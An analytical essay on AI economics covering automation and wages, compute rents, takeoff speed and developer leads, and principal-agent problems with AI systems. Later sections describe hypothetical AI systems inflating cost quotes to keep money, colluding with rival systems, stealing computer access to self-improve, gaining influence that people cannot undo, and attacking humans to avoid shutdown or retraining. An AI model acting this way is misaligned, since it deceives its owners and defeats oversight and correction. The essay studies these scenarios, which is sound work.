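In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024), people can save and build more capital. Tasks differ in complexity, and machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time. The tasks complement each other, so a shortage in one holds back the rest. If machines can do a share $\Phi$ of all tasks, workers earn more than an equivalent unit of capital only while

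$$\frac{K}{L} > \frac{\Phi}{1-\Phi}$$

where $K/L$ is the amount of capital per worker. With ten units of capital per worker, labour stays scarce until machines can do ten-elevenths of all tasks, or about 91 per cent.

Automation helps workers at first, because machines make the economy more productive while the remaining tasks still need people. One of Korinek and Suh's examples has ten units of capital per worker and tasks that depend strongly on each other. The wage in this example rises nearly sevenfold by the time machines can do 83 per cent of tasks, then falls by about 85 per cent as that share reaches 91 per cent. Output ends up eleven times as high as without automation, and owners of capital receive ten-elevenths of it.

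More capital makes workers scarce again, as long as some tasks still require them. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as the result of a race between automation and saving, which they simulate in four scenarios.

| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Each year, a constant share of the tasks still left to humans | Rise indefinitely |
| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | Collapse as full automation approaches |
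| Aggressive AGI | Everything within 5 years | Collapse sooner |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but never all of them | Collapse, then recover as capital catches up |

Growth in the AGI scenarios is about ten times faster than in business as usual, but no amount of saving prevents wages from collapsing once automation is complete, because a unit of capital can then do anything a person can.

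This seems to contradict Restrepo, who proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI, but his starting point is an economy with no compute at all. He argues that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. If they earned less than that in the wider economy, moving them into the zone would raise total output, and a competitive economy would already have made any such improvement. Korinek and Suh's example is consistent with this, because the wage after full automation equals the wage with no automation. The collapse is from a peak in between. Workers today already benefit from a lot of machinery, so Restrepo's result does little to rule out a fall from their current wages.

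It also fails if people in the zone need land or energy, because they have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo replies that combined income from wages and land would still rise. That helps workers who own land but may not help those who pay rent.

According to Korinek and Suh, owners of compute may earn very high returns in the short run, but once people have built enough of it, compute earns the same as any other capital. They add that this adjustment "may last long". If they are right, the $55 in the example is temporary.

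### When rivalry passes the gains on

Customers do much better if compute is never scarce. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) assume that firms can rent compute for as many AI copies as they want at a fixed price, while the number of humans with each skill is fixed. All three work at Google DeepMind and say the paper gives their own views. Firms compete until they make no profit. Their output depends on competence (how well workers do tasks) and coordination (how well they work together as the firm grows).

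The main example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. The coordinators are poor at coding and writing but help the others work together. A coder and a writer who team up are far more productive than either alone, so a human team can outperform an AI system that is better than the team's average member. In the table, running one AI copy costs 1, and a person who stays out of the market gets 0.25.

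| AI available | Pay of a coder or writer | Pay of a coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.15 | 2.41 |
| As good as the average human | 2.90 | 1.30 |
| Better than every human at tasks, with average coordination | 0.39 | 0.48 |

In the second row, all fourteen people still have jobs. Their pay falls because firms can run any number of AI copies, which pushes the price of output down by about a third, to an AI firm's production cost. Part of what humans earned by being scarce now goes to buyers, who gain more as AI gets better at tasks and the price keeps falling.

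Human firms stop growing when a new employee adds less output than the extra meetings and misunderstandings take away. Imas and colleagues show that if AI coordination passes a critical level, output grows more than proportionally with the number of copies, and a large market ends up with one giant AI firm. For example, if doubling the copies multiplied output by about 2.4, a firm could double its output while raising its costs by only about 74 per cent, so a smaller rival couldn't match its prices. Current systems seem to be well short of that level. On one estimate the paper cites, doubling the number of AI agents raises output by only 40 to 60 per cent, although this ignores the value of finishing sooner.

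Even the giant firm makes no profit in the model, because a challenger can always offer to replace the entire industry on better terms. This is a strong assumption. If a challenger had to start small, the giant could set its price just below the challenger's higher costs, and buyers would lose much of the benefit of its size. Imas and colleagues expect regulation, limited capacity and competition among AI providers to prevent such a firm from emerging in practice.

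The fixed price of compute matters just as much. If a shortage has pushed the price of an AI review up to $60, law firms that buy it save nothing, so they have nothing to pass on to clients, however hard they compete.

### How long each kind of scarcity could last

A shortage of compute lasts until supply catches up with demand, which may also be growing. Suppose there is enough compute for 40 reviews but demand for 100. If compute grows by 50 per cent a year and demand by 20 per cent, the shortage lasts just over four years. If demand also grows by 50 per cent, the shortage never ends. Better AI opens up new uses for compute, so the price may not fall even if capacity expands rapidly.

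The rent can also move from one supplier to another. A review needs both chips and electricity. If there are enough chips for 80 reviews but only enough power for 40, an extra chip is useless, and whoever controls the power can take the $55. If new power stations supply enough power for 90 reviews, chips become the limit and their owners can take the $55, even though they have changed nothing. AI that designs better chips would therefore enrich chip owners only if chips were in short supply, and only until the new designs relieved the shortage.

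Chip factories and power stations take time to build, but people can build more of both. AI could shorten that time by doing the design and eventually the construction. Each step still needs materials, sites and permits, and permits depend on politics.

Data are different because a copy costs almost nothing. A dataset stays scarce if its owner can keep others out, as a hospital can with patient records. It can also be scarce because collecting it takes time. Even a superintelligent analyst can't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years. In either case, the rent lasts only until someone finds a good enough substitute.

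Land and raw materials are harder to expand. *Economic growth under transformative AI*, a survey of growth models, suggests that explosive growth could continue until land or energy limits it. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed factor such as minerals to their model, it slows growth, worsens the outlook for wages and eventually leads to stagnation. The owners of the fixed factor can then collect a rent that competition between developers or chip makers would not remove. Restrepo is more optimistic because he expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy as well.

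The last thing that might stay scarce is work that people want a human to do. Hanson considers an economy in which such work keeps a 5 per cent share of income. The economy then doubles every 27 months instead of every 18, and human wages rise with total output. Korinek and Suh get a similar result if society reserves enough jobs for humans, such as priest and judge. Restrepo disagrees, because in his model nobody can charge more than the cost of the compute needed to do the job equally well.

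They disagree about what customers will accept. Suppose AI could match a therapist's work using $80 of compute. If her clients care only about the result, she can't charge more than $80, however rich they become. If they insist on a human, she can raise her price as their incomes grow, because AI can't increase the number of human therapists.

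## When one system pulls ahead of all the others

Every price limit so far has depended on the customer having somewhere else to go, such as a rival developer, an open-weight model or a human professional. If one system improved fast enough to leave all of them behind, competition between developers would end with a winner instead of settling into low prices. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued online about this in late 2008. Yudkowsky expected the rise to be fast and local, meaning that one project would gain most of its ability from its own improvements while the rest of the world barely moved. Hanson expected AI to speed up the whole economy, with no single project outgrowing it. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) collected the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. ("Foom" is slang for the sudden rise.)

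### Hanson's imaginary company

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are unusually useful for improving one another. It sells a few minor patents but keeps its main improvements to itself and uses them to make its toolmakers more productive. It plans to continue this way until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of success.

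Hanson thought Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying to pull ahead by using his own tools to build better ones. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Its tools had never made it radically more productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson thought this was because a useful tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. A secretive project would have to find them all by itself.

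Yudkowsky blamed the failure on weak "recursivity", his word for how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. Engelbart's tools helped his team but didn't make its members cleverer, whereas an AI system that improves its own design also becomes a better designer. Hanson replied that he didn't see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

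They agreed on most of what makes a lead large or small. According to Hanson, the best competitor finishes further ahead of the second if past wins help with the next one, if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if the first to arrive can easily seize something valuable and defend it. The gap is narrower if information leaks, if competitors share standards, or if they buy inputs from each other, because some of the winner's gains then go to its suppliers. Hanson noted that our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, while farming and industry produced much less lopsided results. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily, and thought this was a good sign for the future.

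### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) restated the dispute as a question about returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more capable a system becomes when it uses its abilities to improve itself.

He illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Let $k$ be the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if $k$ is below 1 and grows if it is above. The Chicago pile ran at $k = 1.0006$, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out after a delay. If the pile had reached 1.0006 on the immediate neutrons alone, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. A small change in the return can therefore greatly change the speed of growth, especially if growth no longer has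 to wait for a slow step.

Yudkowsky describes three cases for AI, including a "fizzle" and a "combustion". In the fizzle, each further gain takes exponentially more effort. If 1,000 units of mental work produce 3 units of improvement, 1,003 units might produce only 3.001, so reinvesting the improvement adds almost nothing. In the combustion, the return on reinvestment is slightly above 1, as it has been for the world economy for decades. AI then raises growth gradually, and no single system contributes more than a small part of the total. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this position to Hanson, but notes that Hanson had not confirmed it.

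The third case is the "explosion", in which the return is well above 1 and the system doesn't have to wait for a new chip factory. Yudkowsky's main evidence is human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it, so better brains don't seem to have required exponentially more selection. People have also reinvested the gains from farming and science in many things, but they have never been able to make their own neurons faster.

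Yudkowsky calls his summary of the evolutionary record "incredibly oversimplified", but the record is still evidence against the idea that intelligence has a limit just above the human level. It is weaker evidence about engineering, because engineers search for improvements differently from natural selection. It is barely relevant to whether the gains would go to one project or many.

### Two developers, three months apart

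Suppose two developers follow the same path, but one started three months earlier. Here, capability means the amount of work a system does with a given amount of compute. If capability doubles every four months, the leader's system is always $2^{3/4}$, or about 1.7, times as capable as the other's.

Now suppose that the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 20 per cent less time than the one before.

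| Month | Steady: leader | Steady: leader ÷ rival | Accelerating: leader | Accelerating: rival | Accelerating: leader ÷ rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 12 | 8 | 1.7 | 17 | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| 18 | 23 | 1.7 | 1,280 | 74 | 17 |
| 19 | 27 | 1.7 | 11,000 | 148 | 74 |

The rival makes no mistakes and stays three months behind the leader throughout, so at month 21 it reaches the level the leader had at month 18. But three months is less than one doubling at the start and more than four doublings by month 18. The leader's advantage grows because it depends on the lead in time divided by the doubling time.

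The doubling times (4 months, 3.2, 2.56 and so on) add up to 20 months, so the formula gives infinite capability at month 20. No real process can reach infinite capability, so the acceleration has to stop somewhere, and the size of the lead depends on where it stops.

A large lead in capability is worth little if the leader only sells work that its rival can also do. Suppose the rival can review a contract for $5. A leader 1.7 times ahead can do it for about $3 and gain $2. A leader 17 times ahead can do it for 29 cents and gain $4.71. However far ahead the leader gets, it can't gain more than $5 a review, and this limit falls as the rival improves. The leader can make larger profits from work that the rival can't do at all.

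The amount of work the leader can do may be a greater danger than its sales. Suppose the leader has 5 per cent of the world's compute and every other developer has the rival's capability. With a 1.7-fold lead, the leader can do about 9 per cent as much work as everyone else combined. With a 17-fold lead it can do about 90 per cent as much, and with a 74-fold lead nearly four times as much.

Bostrom calls a lead a decisive strategic advantage if it is large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals, by economic or other means. In *Superintelligence* he argued that a takeoff lasting days or weeks would probably leave no time for a second project to catch up, while one lasting decades would probably produce several powerful systems. Suppose the leader is three months ahead of its closest rival. Its advantage is decisive only if it can use that time to do something its rivals can't undo, such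 as taking control of most of the compute or sabotaging their systems. Otherwise it has to keep accelerating to stay ahead.

### What shrinks the lead

The simplest way for a rival to narrow the gap is to copy the leader. If leaks, hiring or published research cut the rival's delay from three months to one, the leader is 3.5 times ahead at month 18 instead of 17 times ahead. But a month later, with the same one-month delay, it is almost nine times ahead. Copying has to get faster as progress does, and a secretive leader will try to slow it down.

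Physical steps also limit the lead. Factories take time to make chips, and a training run takes time even if the researchers plan it instantly. If no doubling can take less than a month, the leader ends up eight times ahead ($2^3$) and stays there for as long as growth continues. If capability instead hits a ceiling at 1,000 times its starting level, the leader reaches it shortly before month 18, when it is about 15 times ahead. The rival catches up three months later.

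Adding researchers speeds up discovery by less than the increase in their number. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the effective workforce of each leading developer will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands as AI systems join it, but many of these workers would wait for the same experiments or try the same ideas. If the rate of discovery rises only with the square root of the number of researchers, a hundred times as many researchers would make discoveries ten times as fast. In a July 2026 report cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), Phil Trammell argued that limits on working in parallel could delay an explosion even after AI has taken over research.

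A numerical example also illustrates Hanson's point about suppliers. A firm that accounts for 0.1 per cent of world output has to double about ten times to match the rest of the world, assuming everyone else's output stays the same. If it doubles every four months, this takes a little over three years. But if half of its revenue goes to suppliers of chips and power, their income doubles along with its own, so the firm can become enormous but can't outgrow them. Today's developers depend on outsiders to this extent. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure.

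Yudkowsky's scenario therefore depends on the system finding a way around the suppliers. In his version, the system first rewrites its own software and buys or steals access to other people's computers. By the time those gains run out, it can design proteins. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories that will make the molecules within days, then uses the molecules to build tiny factories. If this step is possible, interdependence won't protect anyone for long, unless the step takes years of trial and error, which would give the rest of the world years to respond. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about speed largely because they disagree about steps like this one.

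The system might also choose not to improve itself. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), an AI that wants to make paperclips can improve itself only by creating other AIs with more specialised goals, such as seizing resources. Such an AI might turn on its maker, so the first system faces the same control problem that humans face with AI and may prefer not to create one. The argument fails if a system can improve itself directly or can reliably make its successor share its goals.

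### Why a leader might stop selling

UberTool kept its best tools because using them was worth more than selling them. A developer has to make the same choice with its compute, since any compute that is serving customers isn't available for its own research.

Suppose pausing sales would lengthen the leader's advantage from three months to four. If capability doubles every four months, the leader's system goes from 1.7 to 2 times as capable as its nearest rival's. On the accelerating path at month 18, it goes from 17 to about 30 times as capable. Because the extra month widens the gap far more when progress is accelerating, a developer that earns good money from customers early on may have reason to turn them away later. Selling also helps rivals, who can study the system's answers and train their own models on them.

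But a developer needs money for chips, which comes from sales and from investors who want to see sales. A leader is more likely to stop selling if it already has enough compute or can earn more by using the system in another business.

Suppose a developer uses a system it hasn't released to design a drug, and makes $2 billion from it. Its older public model may still compete with a dozen others at $5 a review, and those prices alone would suggest that customers keep nearly all the surplus. The $2 billion would appear in a drug company's accounts. If the developer used the system to trade securities instead, the gain might not appear anywhere public, and much of it would come from the people on the other side of the trades, who never chose to buy anything from an AI developer.

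Competition can still limit such gains, but it now has to happen in each industry the leader enters. When UberTool enters an industry, it has to undercut the firms already there. Once those firms have closed, it can raise its prices, just as an AI developer could after the human reviewers had left the trade.

Developers in 2026 already keep some capabilities from most customers. In September 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The same month, 9to5Google reported that Google had also restricted initial access to its Gemini 4 Argon. These cases show that a developer can have better capabilities than the ones it sells. OpenAI restricted Astra's cyber tools because of the harm attackers could do with them, so its decision is not evidence of hoarding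 for profit.

Employees may also get a model before customers do. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart of daily AI use by the company's median researcher, measured in dollars. The figure was close to zero in February 2026, levelled off at around $150 in early summer, then climbed steeply from late July to about $600 by late August. Willison's best guess is that the climb began when staff got access to the model that OpenAI released as GPT-6 Astra in September. If so, they had it for about a month before anyone outside the company. A one-month lead matters little while capability doubles every four months, but it would matter a great deal if capability doubled every few weeks.

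### How strong the feedback loop was in 2026

Whether a lead of a few months can turn into domination depends on how much improvements in AI speed up AI research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out how strong this effect has to be. They call progress a self-sustaining acceleration if it keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and training compute.

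Let $A$ be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much compute to train a model of a given ability. A higher $A$ changes how hard the next discovery is, and it also makes AI systems more capable, so they contribute more to research. Let $E$ be the percentage by which these two effects together speed up discoveries when $A$ rises by 1 per cent. Growth in $A$ slows over time if $E$ is below 1, stays steady if $E$ equals 1, and accelerates if $E$ is above 1.

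The same threshold determines what happens to a lead. In the table, the steady column corresponds to $E = 1$ and the accelerating column to $E$ of about 1.3. If $E$ is one half, progress eventually grows with the square of time, so a developer with a three-month head start is about 1.8 times ahead after a year and 1.2 times ahead after three. Below the threshold, the leader's relative advantage shrinks even if the follower copies nothing and works no faster.

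To estimate where AI stands, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite the condition as a product of three numbers, which has to exceed 1:

- The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They take both to have tripled each year, which makes this number 1.
- The response of capability to algorithms is about 6.5, if capability is the exponential of a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests.
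- The response of research effort to capability is the percentage by which one more point on that index raises effective research effort. Almost no direct evidence exists for this one.

Each extra point therefore has to raise research productivity by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so the condition would hold if switching to it made Anthropic's research at least that much more productive.

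Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. In 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded, which puts the product of the three numbers at a little under 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, though it seems to be getting stronger.

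The 9 per cent could easily be too high or too low. According to the paper, the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A survey of technical workers by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems and employs two of the paper's nine authors, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain over 16 points is only 4 per cent a point. But the 9 per cent could be too low because the gains probably came late. If the whole fourfold increase came with the last nine points, the loop is already at the threshold.

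The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold drops to about 7 per cent, so 9 per cent is enough. But research effort may also have grown faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. The calculation is good evidence that the loop is within a factor of two or three of the threshold, but it does little to show which side of it AI will be on next year.

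Even a loop above the threshold could stall. Suppose training a model has two parts that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that part a hundred times as efficient only about doubles overall efficiency, because the other part still needs as much compute as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind. They also think AI might get very good at optimising algorithms, where it can check its results quickly, but improve slowly at the messier work that most customers pay for. A developer could then be far ahead at AI research and only slightly ahead in the value of what it sells.

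Compute for experiments is another possible bottleneck. In 2024 about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. If a large team of AI researchers needs far more compute to test its ideas, the developer with the most chips gains more than the one with the cleverest system. Some algorithmic improvements also work well only at large scale, so they help little until the developer has more training compute.

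None of these obstacles is certain to hold. In a July note for METR, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill wrote that the evidence for each isn't overwhelming, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The full paper warns that developers with only slightly different technical skill could then end up with very different power over the world.

A small public contest gives some support to Hanson's view that progress consists of many small insights. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 improvements made the training 33 times as fast, an average of about 4 per cent each. METR estimates that a further 1 per cent improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, most of it spent on ideas that fail. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a version that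 was already highly optimised, and they made only small contributions. But contestants can build on each other's work because the entries are public, whereas a secretive developer's rivals could not build on its work. The test also used models older than the strongest systems of late 2026, so it is weak evidence of how those would do.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic has published the most about using its own AI to develop better AI. In September 2026 it said that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February, according to ratings by its own models, but that it had found no sustained doubling of its research speed. These findings are consistent, because even if Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people took as long as before on the rest, research would go only about 35 per cent faster. AI would have to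 eliminate half of the total time to double the speed.

Anthropic claims in its amended prospectus, according to Financial Express, that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to its code in September. The same caution applies to this claim, because if coding was never the slowest part of the research, automating nearly all of it does not speed up the slowest part.

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned public sale of shares, with the American securities regulator on 26 October. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the core of the business plan as "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and thinks Anthropic is telling investors that it will lose to its rivals without it. In 2008 Yudkowsky said he would be suspicious of an UberTool that talked about discounted future cash flows, because its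 founders wouldn't be acting as if they believed in it. Unlike UberTool, Anthropic sells its models while it tries to close the loop, and it took in about $17 billion from July to September.

The amended version of 2 November is more specific about the loop. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Anthropic warns that it may soon reach its own threshold for sharply accelerated AI-driven progress, although it has not found that any current model exceeds it. The company admits it has not always noticed large accelerations promptly and may miss them again. A prospectus has to warn investors of risks, and an exciting risk can help sell shares, so the warning alone is weak evidence that the threshold is close. The admission is more informative because it gives Anthropic no obvious advantage. If a developer can miss an acceleration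 in its own laboratory, its rivals and regulators are even more likely to miss it.

Anthropic also says it does not currently expect to be able to use Claude safely to design and build new leading models without meaningful human oversight. It is considering a change to its safety policy to keep people in control of that work. Human review would then set a minimum time for each round of improvement, like the one-month minimum in the example. A rival that skipped the review could go faster, so a more careful leader might lose a three-month lead.

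## When AI systems pursue gains of their own

People who check an AI system's work slow it down, but they also limit what it can keep for itself. Suppose the system that reviews contracts has a goal of its own and buys compute on its owner's account. Each review needs $5 of compute, but the system claims to need $15 and spends the other $10 on its own goal.

That $10 is an agency rent, which the system can keep because its principal, the person or firm it works for, can't fully check its work. The contract still gets a proper review, so the $10 can go unnoticed. If the developer is the only seller and charges $60, its gain falls from $55 to $45 and the customer loses nothing. If two developers compete on price and their systems both pad the bill, the price settles at $15 and the customer keeps $85 instead of $95.

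### What keeps the quote honest

Suppose an AI system costs $5 to run but quotes a higher figure and keeps the difference. An independent rival that quotes $5 exposes the overcharge. If the rival is honest but less efficient and needs $12, the better system can quote just under $12 and keep almost $7. It can't keep more than the difference between the two running costs, so a system far ahead of every honest rival can keep the most.

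If a rival system also quotes $15, comparing the quotes won't reveal that the first was inflated. The two systems could give the same figure without having agreed on it. They may have learned to overstate costs from similar training, or each may predict that quoting $5 would end the arrangement for both. Experiments can test whether AI agents coordinate in this way without an explicit agreement. Buying from two developers therefore offers less protection than it appears to, unless their systems are likely to go wrong in different ways.

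The owner can also audit the system's quotes. If audits catch one padded quote in ten, the system gains $10 on each of the other nine, so audits deter it only if getting caught costs it more than $90. A system that owns nothing can't pay a fine, but its owner can retrain it or shut it down, and it then loses whatever it would have kept later. A system that expects a newer model to replace it next month has little to lose.

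An owner sometimes earns more by tolerating the rent. Suppose a review is worth $100 to the owner, half of all reviews need $5 of compute and half need $15, and only the system can tell which. Paying $15 every time leaves the owner $85 a review. Paying $5 gets only the cheaper half done, for an average of $47.50 a review. The owner therefore pays $15 and lets the system keep $10 on each of the cheaper reviews.

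If a review is worth only $20, paying $15 for each one leaves the owner $5 per review. Paying $5 leaves an average of $7.50, even though only the easy half get done. The owner therefore pays $5, and the hard reviews never happen, although each would have been worth more than it cost. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) calls the gap between what a principal intended and what the system does agency loss. Here the owner loses the net value of the hard reviews and the system doesn't gain it, so the loss can be large even when the system's rent is small.

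A more intelligent system does not necessarily keep more of the gains. Suppose the owner knows that a review is worth $100 and thinks the system's cost of producing it is equally likely to be any figure from $0 to $100. The owner's best take-it-or-leave-it offer is then $50. A system that needs $5 accepts and keeps $45, however intelligent it is. This result holds only if the owner knows what the review is worth and can walk away.

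### Christiano and Hanson on abler agents

In *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) describes a future in which owners have lost both protections. He argues that machine learning makes it much easier to pursue goals that people can measure quickly than goals that they can't. An AI system can learn by trial and error how to persuade voters to support a candidate, but not how to help them work out whether that candidate would bring about the society they want. Similarly, investors might end up surrounded by advisers who are very good at making them feel successful. If so, they would no longer know whether the review was worth $100 or nothing.

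The second part of *What failure looks like* concerns systems that try to expand their own influence. Many different goals would give a system a reason to do this, and such a system would try to pass whatever test people set for it. Christiano fears that many of these systems could eventually fail together. An automated company, for example, might take the money for itself. By then people may no longer be able to stop relying on these systems. Christiano told AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI risk, that once people have delegated their work to 100 billion AI employees, they have no other way to get it done, and the employees could stop anyone who tried to undo the change.

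Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that the catastrophe Christiano describes doesn't fit what economists have found about agents. He finds it plausible that rents and failures grow roughly in line with the value of the work. If AI made the work ten times as valuable, the systems and their owners would then each keep about ten times as much. Christiano's catastrophe would require losses to grow so much faster than the value of the work that owners ended up worse off than before.

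Hanson also points out that economic models usually assume perfectly rational agents and still predict modest rents. He gives the example of a rich twelve-year-old who has to choose people to manage the estate, and doubts that the child would do worse, on average, with smarter candidates.

But the child's managers live among other adults who are as clever as they are and who enforce the law. If every judge, auditor and police officer were also an agent of the same kind, the child would be much less safe. Hanson himself says agents are harder to control when they are unusual, when they can easily coordinate, and when their actions are hidden from other agents as well as from the principal. A leading AI system might have no close substitute, and copies of one system might coordinate very easily. Some traits that come with intelligence could therefore raise the rent, even if intelligence alone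 does not.

Economists have also done little work on agents who are far more capable than their principals. Most of their models assume that the principal knows every option open to the agent, even if she can't see which one it takes, and that a court will enforce the contract. In models where the agent can do things the principal has never thought of, the results depend heavily on what the modeller assumes she overlooks. Hanson replies that critics can accuse any theory of leaving out some combination of assumptions, and that those who think AI is special should argue for that.

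He is right about the burden of proof for a sudden collapse in what owners get from each task. But Christiano doesn't think his scenario requires unusually large rents. Ordinary rents would be enough if AI systems saved and reinvested them until the systems had more influence than people. The worst harm would come later, when the systems used that influence. Principal-agent models estimate how much an agent can keep, but they don't describe what it later does with its savings.

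There is little direct evidence from AI systems. In a comment on *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a researcher behind a 2023 experiment by Phelps and Ranson reports that agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their customer's objectives in a simple online shopping task. GPT-3.5 adjusted its behaviour more when the experimenters changed how unevenly information was shared, while GPT-4 followed its earlier training more rigidly. This shows that an agent can put other aims ahead of its customer's, but not that it takes anything for itself. Both models are also now very old.

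### Why an abler system might still hire people

A system that has saved some resources can buy whatever else it needs from people or try to take it. The usual argument that it would buy relies on comparative advantage, which depends on what each side gives up to do a task, not on who does it better. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) illustrates the argument with an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers.

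Suppose an hour of compute lets this AI either find primes that it values at $1,000 or pilot robots that service ten server racks. The AI therefore gives up $100 worth of primes for each rack it services. A human takes an hour to service one rack and could earn $20 elsewhere. Any wage between $20 and $100 leaves both better off, even though the AI services racks ten times as fast. If the AI becomes ten times better at finding primes and no better at servicing racks, it will pay a human up to $1,000 a rack.

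The wage can be anywhere in that range, so the argument doesn't show who gets most of the gain. If many people want the job and only one AI is hiring, competition pushes the wage down towards $20 and the AI keeps nearly $80 a rack.

The range also depends on compute staying scarce. Because the AI can copy itself, only a shortage of hardware or power to run the copies limits how much work it can do. If it can rent an hour of compute for $50 and service ten racks in that hour, it won't pay a human more than $5 to service one. The same rule holds in Restrepo's model, where a worker earns the value of the compute she saves.

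Yudkowsky objects that the argument from comparative advantage shows only that trade is better than no trade, whereas a powerful system would weigh trade against taking. Suppose the worker lives on land and uses energy that could instead run computers worth $150 an hour to the AI, while her labour saves it at most $100 an hour. If the law protects her land, she can rent it out for up to $150 an hour and may never need to work. If the law doesn't protect it, the AI gains more by removing her than by hiring her. Many horses were slaughtered after cars arrived, even though they could still pull carts.

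Salib and Goldstein accept part of this, saying that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and leave people to starve. But people need energy to live and don't need AI chips, so an AI with plenty of power and too few chips could pay people in energy and still gain. They add that a more capable AI might end the energy shortage itself, perhaps by building fusion reactors. It might also end the chip shortage, and then it would have no reason to hire anyone.

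### Contract and property rights for AI systems

Under current law an AI system is property, and its owner may delete or retrain it at will. Salib and Goldstein expect owners to use this power, because a system whose goals overlap with the owner's by 40 per cent is worth much less than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. A capable system can foresee this and has reason to strike first. They represent the situation with these payoffs:

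| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| **Humans leave AIs alone** | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Humans can attack by shutting the AIs down, retraining them or controlling them completely, and AIs can attack by permanently depriving humans of power. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by attacking whatever the other does. Both therefore attack, and each gets 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would have had if neither attacked. Threatening the AIs with punishment hardly helps, because they already expect to be shut down.

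A legal right not to be shut down doesn't reliably help either. It moves value from humans to AIs, and it must give the AIs more than the 1,000 they would get from a fight to keep them from attacking. It must also leave humans more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone, or they have no reason to keep it. If a one-sided attack yields 5,000, humans can give up 1,500 and keep 3,500. If it yields only 3,999, no division works, because giving up 1,000 leaves humans with 2,999.

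Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which corporations already have. AIs and humans could then make ordinary deals, such as an hour of compute in exchange for work on a vaccine. A court could enforce deals this small, whereas no court would be left to enforce a contract not to attack once an attack had succeeded. Each deal also leaves both sides better off. If a deal is worth 3 to each side, each has gained 5,001 after 1,667 deals, which is more than it could get from a successful attack.

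The calculation assumes that a gain in the distant future is worth as much as a gain today. Salib and Goldstein say discounting would generally just mean more deals are needed. But if each deal is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3,000, and the AI does better by attacking. Trading is better only if the decline is below 0.06 per cent a deal. A small chance after each deal that trade will end has the same effect as discounting. The payoffs are only illustrative, and if each deal brought larger gains, trading could remain better despite a steeper decline. Still, an AI that expects people to become useless to it fairly soon has much less reason to keep trading.

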